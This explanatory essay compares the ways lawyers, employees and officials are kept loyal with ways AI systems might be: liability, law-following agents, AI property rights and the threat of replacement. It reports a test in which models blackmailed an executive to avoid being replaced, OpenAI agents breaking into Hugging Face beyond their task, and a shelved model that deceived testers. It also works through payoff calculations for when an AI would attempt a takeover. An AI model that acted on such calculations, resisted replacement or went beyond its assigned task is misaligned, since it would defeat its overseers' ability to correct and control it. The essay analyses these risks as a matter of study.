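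A lawyer who steals from a client can lose their licence to practise. The client can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges. If the lawyer has already spent the money, a client compensation fund may repay some of it.

Suppose that an unscrupulous lawyer's career is worth 100 to her and she could steal 30 from a client. If she only had to return the money when someone noticed, failure would leave her with 100, and she would have nothing to lose by trying. If she would also lose her licence, failure would leave her with 0, and stealing would be worthwhile only if her chance of success were above 100/130, or 77%. A prison sentence that lowered the value of failure to −50 would raise this threshold to 150/180, or 83%. The licence provides most of the deterrence in this example, but it would provide less near retirement. If the rest of her career were worth only 10, the threshold would be 67%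 even with the prison sentence.

Most of the lawyers whom Illinois sanctioned in 2024 were over 60 and had practised for at least 30 years, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration & Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025). This fits the example, but there are other explanations. A third of the sanctioned lawyers had problems with substance abuse or mental health, and 60% worked alone, with no partner to notice mistakes.

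### How often lawyers face discipline

The American Bar Association (ABA) collects figures on lawyer discipline from the states. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports that 2,872 lawyers received public discipline in 2018, including 1,374 suspensions and 631 disbarments. Agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints that year. Since 1998 the share of lawyers disciplined each year has stayed between 0.22% and 0.38%. If the risk were the same for every lawyer in every year, between 8% and 14% would face discipline during a forty-year career.

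Disbarment is much rarer. ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) puts the number of US lawyers at 1.37 million, so 631 disbarments a year would affect about one lawyer in 2,200, or 1.8% over forty years. Recent state figures are also low. Washington disciplined 45 lawyers in 2025, of whom seven lost their licences and six resigned to avoid discipline, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *2025 Snapshot* (2026).

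These figures are a poor measure of disloyalty. In Illinois the most common complaint, at 25% of the total, was neglect of a case, and a lawyer who forgets a deadline has not betrayed anyone for gain. The public figures also omit misconduct that was sanctioned privately. In 2003, 2,495 lawyers received private sanctions and 3,725 received public ones (LawSites' *More than 6,200 lawyers sanctioned* (2005)). Because the system relies heavily on complaints, it will miss many thefts that clients do not notice. The figures may also reflect who attracts complaints. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* describes a report in which 46% of Black lawyers had received at least one complaint between 1990 and 2009, compared with 32% of white lawyers.

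Payments from compensation funds are a closer measure of theft. A quiz in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month December 2024* (2024) lists four possible totals for the Texas fund's payments in the previous year. The highest, $889,140, would be less than $10 for each lawyer in the state. But the fund pays only eligible victims of theft or of a failure to refund unearned fees, and victims who never discover their loss cannot claim.

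The record suggests that few lawyers steal from their clients, or at least that few are caught, but it doesn't show how many would steal if they had no licence to lose.

### The gaps in every contract

A lawyer's duties are broad because nobody could list everything a lawyer should or should not do for a client. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that contracts and the objectives developers give AI share this problem. A complete contract would specify the helper's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot think of everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot check some of the things that matter. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose and agree to fill it when they know more.

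"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows an example from earlier research on AI safety. A firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, because there were none when she signed it. When a vase later appears in her path, she walks round it, because she might otherwise have to pay for the breakage, lose her job or feel ashamed. In effect, courts and shared norms have added a term about vases to her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term, so it knocks the vase over.

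A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem, because if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, most people would not care about the vase unless it was sacred to the patients. Stronger incentives can also make matters worse, since a worker who earns more per box has more reason to rush. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They think that external penalties, such as damages, would be hard to transfer to AI, but that designers could build in something like guilt.

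Language models have made it much easier for AI systems to predict what people will object to. A current model is trained on enough human writing to predict that people object to broken vases, but it may still give that objection too little weight. A human contractor with the same assignment as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face would presumably have understood, without a written rule, that the assignment did not include breaking into another company.

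### Who pays when an AI agent does harm

If a worker breaks a vase, the owner can sue her. Suing an AI agent would be pointless, because it has no money, licence or liberty to lose. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how US law could make people and companies pay instead.

Suppose an AI agent that handles insurance claims sends a customer's medical records to the wrong company. If a court treats the agent as a defective product, the customer can claim against any firm in the supply chain, usually without proving that the firm was careless. If the court treats the agent's work as a service, it will ask whether the firm that used the agent took reasonable care. That firm might be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. Even if it took care, it might be vicariously liable, as employers are for wrongs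 that employees commit in the course of their work.

Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. But legal agency requires both sides to consent, and they argue that current AI agents cannot really consent. This is one reason many scholars prefer product liability. Another is that users often cannot find or fix a defect, but the provider may be able to. Providers may object that they cannot foresee how customers will use their agents. Providers and customers could divide the risk by contract, but legislators and courts first need to settle who is liable by default.

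Liability gives companies a reason to train and monitor their agents carefully, but it restrains the agents only indirectly. An agent that behaved well to spare its developer a fine would already have much of the loyalty that the fine was meant to replace. The incentive also stops growing once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if its agent causes $1 trillion of damage.

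Some legislators have therefore imposed duties on developers before any harm occurs. In 2025 California enacted a law that makes AI companies, rather than the AI systems themselves, responsible for testing whether their most advanced systems can give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*).

### Building agents that obey the law

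In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose placing legal duties on AI agents themselves and requiring developers to build agents that obey those duties. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law. They call an agent that does not follow the law an "AI henchman". They are most concerned about government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. In a companion article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should not give agents power before verifying that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

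Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code, which works badly for phrases like "reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues observe that current models can read statutes in ordinary language. Future agents could also track changes in the law and consult a lawyer about hard cases.

The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues relies little on punishing the agent. They want agents with "a strong motivation to obey the law". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a contrasting "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what the courts may do to him, and who is therefore a deterred helper. In the formula, a motivation to obey the law raises c, the cost of trying, and leaves F unchanged. So although the proposal uses legal rules, it works more like character than like the threat of disbarment.

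Law-following AI has the same weakness as other attempts to instil character, because an agent that recognises tests might obey the law only during them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis, under which agents would have duties without the full rights of legal persons. It also questions whether the proposal is technically feasible.

A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea, asked why developers should encode laws when they could encode what people want, since an AI system that does what people want will follow any obviously good law anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. That is true, but it doesn't answer the commenter, who was comparing law-following agents with agents that do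 what people want. O'Keefe and colleagues make the better argument that law is a more legitimate standard than values, because legislatures and courts make law in public, whereas a developer may choose a model's values in private.

Some ways of gaining power are legal. Stalin had the authority to make the appointments that helped him gain power, and an AI system that lawfully bought up most of the economy would not break a rule against theft. A government that controls the legislature can also change the law before giving an order that would have been illegal. Law-following agents would make a coup by decree harder, but they might carry out a takeover that followed the proper procedures.

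### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, and ask how the law could make peace worthwhile for both sides. They model the conflict as a game between two players, people and AI systems. Each can attack, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. The AI side's payoff comes first in each cell.

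| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. Threatening to punish the AI side would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down or retrain it.

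Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose people grant this right but still make AI systems work for them, and the AI side gets 1,500 by obeying while people get 3,500. The AI side then does better by obeying than by fighting, which is worth 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI side. People could also withdraw the right later, and the AI side would know this.

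"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Everyday trades are small enough to enforce. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack would be. An attack would end the trading, so both sides would do better to keep the peace.

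If AI systems owned property, courts could also penalize them by taking it away. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, with heavy penalties for violations.

Their calculation treats a trade many years from now as worth as much as one today. They acknowledge this but write that discounting would generally just mean more trades. That is not always so. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, trading for ever is worth

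3 / (1 − d),

which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace is still better if the players discount the future by less than about 20% a year. With one trade a year, the limit is 0.06%. An AI system that expects a newer model to replace it within months may discount the future much more heavily than that.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side still has to trust the other. Let V be the total worth of trading, and q the AI side's estimate of the chance that people will attack. Trading is better for it when

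V(1 − q) > 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q).

If V is 5,001, q has to be below 0.1%, but q can be almost 50% if V is 6,000 and almost 91% if V is 15,000. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, partly to show that people intend to trade. This seems sensible if the gains from trade are large, but if they are barely large enough, slight suspicion on either side could lead to an attack.

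Some evidence suggests that trade also promotes peace among people. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in such studies have roughly equal abilities, and it is unclear whether the effect would hold if their abilities differed greatly.

### Whether the courts would be strong enough

Everyday trades also depend on courts that can enforce them. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 if there is no court, and 2 if a court enforces the contract. On average, cheating is therefore worth less than keeping the bargain only if the chance of enforcement is above two-thirds. Some buyers might stay honest under weaker courts because they want future business. But courts would have to collect debts from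 AI systems that may be able to hide money or move copies of themselves abroad. They would also have to rule against people in favour of AI systems, which could be unpopular.

Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have these rights without being human. But O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the law controls corporations through the people who act for them. A judge can imprison a company's directors, for example, whereas an AI system trading on its own account might have no person acting for it whom the law could punish.

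Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI system that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They think such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because even one that is better than people at everything may benefit from hiring them. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, but saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein concede, however, that a system short of energy would do better to let people starve, because they use up the energy it needs.

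Rights could also help a system become that powerful, by letting it earn money and buy more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is "practically assured" without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. That holds in their game, where attacking is always the better move, but a system deterred from attacking would keep serving even without rights. They answer that a system that needs only more money to become a threat is already hard to control, but some such systems might still have waited to attack.

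For the manager of the family firm, lawful prosperity worth 900 raised the required chance of success from 12% to about 93%. An AI system with the same payoffs and a 5% chance of success would not attack, with or without rights, but it would attack if the wealth it earned through those rights eventually raised its chance to 95%.

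## Dismissal and replacement

Most employers sack a dishonest clerk and hire another rather than go to court, since dismissal is quicker and requires less proof. Hinton had this power in mind when he said that an assistant is someone you can fire.

The threat of dismissal restrains a helper only if the job is better than what the helper would have without it, the principal can find a substitute, and the principal has the power to remove the helper. A surgeon with five job offers has little to fear from the hospital, a village with only one doctor will tolerate rudeness, and a board cannot sack a founder who holds most of the votes.

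### What a job has to be worth

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), the economists Shapiro and Stiglitz worked out how much better than the alternative a job has to be to deter slacking. In their model, each worker either works properly or slacks, and employers sack any slacker they catch but cannot watch everyone all the time. If sacked workers could walk into an equally good job the same day, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everybody would slack. Each employer therefore tries to pay more than the others. Wages rise everywhere, employers hire fewer people, and some are left without work. This unemployment makes dismissal painful and gives employers a supply of replacements.

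A worker will work properly if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from dismissal, is at least as great as the effort saved by slacking. For the wage w, this means that

w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(b/u + r).

Here z is unemployment benefit, e is the value the worker puts on the effort, and u is the unemployment rate. The other terms are annual rates: q is the rate at which employers catch slackers, b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, and r is the rate at which they discount the future.

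Suppose that a clerk would give up $10,000 a year to avoid the effort of working, and could claim $10,000 a year in unemployment benefits. On average, the employer takes a year to catch a clerk who slacks, and clerks stay for five years. Unemployment and the discount rate are both 5%. To deter slacking, the employer must pay at least 10,000 + 10,000 + 10,000 × (0.2/0.05 + 0.05) = $60,500 a year. If the employer could always see whether the clerk was working, $20,000 would be enough. The table shows how the required wage changes with unemployment and the quality of supervision.

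| Unemployment | Average time to catch a slacker | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | $120,500 |
| 5% | 1 year | $60,500 |
| 10% | 1 year | $40,500 |
| 5% | 6 months | $40,250 |
| 5% | 4 years | $182,000 |

Even at $60,500, the clerk would lose only about $10,000 by getting sacked, because finding an equally good job would take about three months. That is enough to prevent slacking, but it would hardly deter a clerk who saw a good chance of taking over the firm. The model doesn't include such a clerk. Unlike a slacker, a helper who seizes power gains control over his own dismissal, so the threat of dismissal deters him only to the extent that the attempt might fail.

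Real dismissals often harm workers more than this. Shapiro and Stiglitz mention moving expenses, skills that only one employer can use, and damage to a worker's reputation, which their model leaves out by treating all workers as identical. They also consider asking workers for a deposit that they would lose if they slacked. But an employer could falsely accuse an honest worker and keep the deposit, and a threat works only if the helper expects to avoid the punishment by behaving well.

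### Companies run by their managers

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that the owners of many large American companies no longer controlled them. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), Means had sorted the 200 largest companies by type of control, from complete ownership to "management control", where no shareholder owns enough to choose the directors. About 44% were under management control.

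The managers did not have to plot for this. As companies grew, Mizruchi (2004) explains, shares spread among many small investors and the original owners found it harder to keep a majority. Suppose that replacing a poor manager would make a company worth $10 million more, but that a campaign to persuade the other shareholders would cost $100,000. A shareholder with 5% of the company would gain $500,000 and should campaign, but one with 0.1% would gain only $10,000 and should not, even though the shareholders together would be far better off.

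*The Modern Corporation* described shareholders in this position, and *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* calls them "rationally apathetic". If they voted at all, they usually approved whatever the company recommended. So in practice, managers could choose the directors who were supposed to supervise them, much as Stalin helped choose the committee he answered to.

*Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2011) discusses a series of papers that question how widely ownership was separated from control. Around 1940, one family or a few families still controlled about 40% of the 200 largest companies. But even on a cautious count, many managers had little reason to fear their shareholders, and they mostly went on making goods and paying dividends. Some of them presumably also paid themselves too much. Lenders and courts still limited what managers could do.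 Dismissing them had become hard, but a rich buyer could still do it by buying up the scattered shares.

### Officials who are hard to dismiss

Congress and successive presidents deliberately made American civil servants hard to dismiss. For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency gave government jobs to its supporters. In 1881 a disappointed job-seeker shot President Garfield, and Congress responded with a law requiring competitive examinations for some posts. According to the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*, the law also banned dismissing officials for refusing to give money or political service to a party. At first it covered only about 10% of the government's 132,000 employees.

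The Pendleton Act did not give federal employees a general right to keep their jobs. *The Continuing Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) traces that right to an 1897 order by President McKinley. Under the order, officials in posts filled by examination could be removed only for just cause and on written charges that they could answer. It was up to the president to enforce this rule. Theodore Roosevelt and Taft later threatened to dismiss employees who lobbied Congress without going through their department heads, and in 1912 Congress passed the Lloyd–La Follette Act, which strengthened McKinley's rule.

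The protection existed mainly to stop politicians from misusing the threat of dismissal. In the 1930s, supervisors at the Works Progress Administration, a job-creation agency outside the examination system, made workers who badly needed their wages pay political contributions. Johnson and Libecap argue that the president and Congress both accepted limits on dismissal because neither could safely stop competing for control of officials while the other continued. The power to dismiss makes a helper obey whoever holds it, who may not be the proper principal. The same would apply to an AI system that one executive could retrain or switch off without asking anyone.

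Tenured officials have not overthrown an American government, partly because tenure protects their jobs but not their power. Politicians can change a policy, cut a budget or abolish an office without firing anyone. Officials can still be fired for misconduct, and under the Hatch Acts of 1939 and 1940 they could be fired immediately for taking an active part in a political campaign. An official would also need many colleagues' help to defy the government on a large scale, and most of them presumably believe that elected politicians should decide.

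The wage model is also evidence that officials do not work only out of fear of dismissal. If the clerk's employer could dismiss only one in four of the slackers it caught, that would be equivalent to taking four years to catch each one, and the wage needed would be $182,000. Governments rarely pay clerks close to that. Either many protected officials slack or something other than fear keeps them working, and both are probably true. Some of the Indian government nurses in Hanna and Wang's study often skipped work, but others turned up.

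Officials have used their influence to make themselves harder to remove. Johnson and Libecap say that federal employees lobbied effectively and won more protection than was needed to keep party politics out of the civil service. By the time the two wrote, it was very hard for a supervisor to dismiss a federal employee. This reduced the principal's control, but it was not a seizure of power, because the employees lobbied openly and Congress voted for the protections.

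### A dismissal that did not last

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he got his job back five days later.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but little other leverage over him. Within three days Microsoft had offered him a job running a new research group, so he had a good alternative. The board also struggled to find a substitute. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she worked to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her too.

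On the Monday after the dismissal, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Like the officers in the garrison, each employee had more reason to join as others did, since nobody wants to be left behind in an empty company. They also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Shontell judged that deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

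Both sides testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was a director at the time of the dismissal, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that the directors told almost nobody about the dismissal beforehand because they expected Altman to fight it.

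Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. According to the Daily Journal, he doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him and said that "they asked me to come back the next morning". A law firm's review, summarised by OpenAI, found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of Altman's return, oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2023) had announced.

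The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the verdict did not depend on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. The staff letter does not settle that question either, since employees may have signed because they trusted Altman, wanted to sell their shares, or feared for the company. Sutskever testified that he signed to save OpenAI from destruction. Murati, who had her own concerns about Altman's leadership, said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore order (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, in Chinese).

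Whichever account is right, the board could not make its decision last, because too many people had come to depend on the man it dismissed. A helper need not intend this. A chief executive may become indispensable through excellent work as well as through scheming, and the board will find him hard to remove in either case.

### Withdrawing a model

Removing an AI model looks easier than dismissing a person. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that the order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale. According to Lawfare, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. About two weeks later, the department let some trusted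 partners use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press), and both models were back by 1 July.

The episode shows that a government can quickly stop the public from using two of the most capable models. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would accept removal, because the government was acting against Anthropic rather than punishing the models for misconduct, and Anthropic still had the weights.

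OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was more like turning someone down at the end of a trial period. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was due in October 2026 and could do more complex work with less human help. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision presumably cost OpenAI some revenue, but no customer had built anything on the model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

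AI helpers are easier to replace than human ones in two respects. Employers can rarely examine a human candidate as thoroughly as an AI model, and they seldom have a better person ready within two months. The advantage is smaller if the new model comes from the same developer and shares the old one's faults.

### When customers depend on a model

A model is harder to remove once it is part of many products. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. The chairs considered this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record. Nobody can withdraw such a model from every company at once, because each company runs its own copy. Each would have to find a replacement, test it and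 repair whatever stopped working.

The chairs want to restrict these models, so they have a reason to stress the danger of waiting. Their estimate is still plausible for large systems that rely on one model's particular behavior. A firm that has designed its software to work with several models could switch much faster.

Suppose a firm plans to replace an AI agent in a year, and replacing it now would cost an extra $2 million. Even if the agent wastes $1.9 million over the year, the firm does better to keep it until then. A human employee has similar protection if nobody else understands the accounts, but one model may be in this position in thousands of firms at once. A regulator that wanted to withdraw the model would then face objections from all of them, much as OpenAI's board faced objections from its staff.

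Some customers may avoid this dependence after seeing a sudden withdrawal. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that the June shutdown gave the world a reason not to depend on American AI. But customers who move to downloadable models to avoid a shutdown also make a justified withdrawal harder.

If people came to distrust all advanced models rather than just one, the only substitutes would be older software and people. A firm that had dismissed its bookkeepers five years earlier could not quickly return to doing the accounts by hand. Keeping some staff practised in the work would be expensive, but it would help keep the threat of removing the models credible.

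### What a model stands to lose

A dismissed clerk keeps a home, friends and the chance of another job, whereas a retired AI model may never run again, and retraining may change its goals. This matters to the model only if it has lasting goals. If its only goal is to finish today's task, it loses nothing by being retired next month. If it has a goal for how the world should be in ten years, it could lose the chance to achieve it, unless its successor has the same goal.

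A heavier loss should deter misconduct more, provided the helper can avoid it by behaving well. But developers routinely retire models that have done nothing wrong, because newer ones are better. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that workers who expect to leave soon have more reason to cheat. If the clerk expected to stay for six months instead of five years, and had the same prospects after dismissal, the wage needed to deter cheating would rise from $60,500 to $78,500.

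The effect on a seizure of power can be greater. A manager of the family firm who had no scruples, and would lose only his job by failing, needed a 1% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If the owner is about to replace him anyway, he has nothing to lose, and any chance of success is worth taking. Employers seem to understand this danger, since many disable an employee's passwords before announcing a dismissal.

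In 2025 Anthropic tested how models from several developers would react in a similar position. In one fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models often did the same. The scenario was contrived to leave the models few other options, and those models are now several generations old. They may have been imitating the kind of story the scenario resembled, so the result does not show that they had lasting aims of their own, though even an imitated threat could do harm in a real company.

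Later that year Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One reason was that the prospect of replacement had led some models to misbehave in tests.

How much such a promise reduces the danger depends partly on which models qualify. Suppose a model is certain to be retired, so H = 0, and the other values are those first given for the family firm (S = 1000, F = −100 and c = 20). Its threshold is 120/1100, or 10.9%. Suppose also that preservation is worth 50 to the model. If the developer preserves every model, including those that have tried to seize power, both H and F rise by 50 and the threshold rises only to 120/1050, or 11.4%. If it preserves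 only models that have not tried to seize power, only H rises and the threshold becomes 170/1100, or 15.5%.

A conditional promise therefore deters more in this example, but it has the same problem as the worker's forfeited money, because a developer could falsely accuse a model to get out of the promise. The temptation should be small, since storing a file costs little. A more serious problem is that the model may not value preservation. Stored weights do nothing, so a model that wants to change the world would value them only if it expected somebody to run them again.

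Developers could instead try to train models not to mind replacement. Such a model would have no reason to resist removal, but the threat of removal would not deter it from misconduct either. The developer would have to rely on the model's other motives to prevent harm, and could use removal only to stop harm that had already begun.
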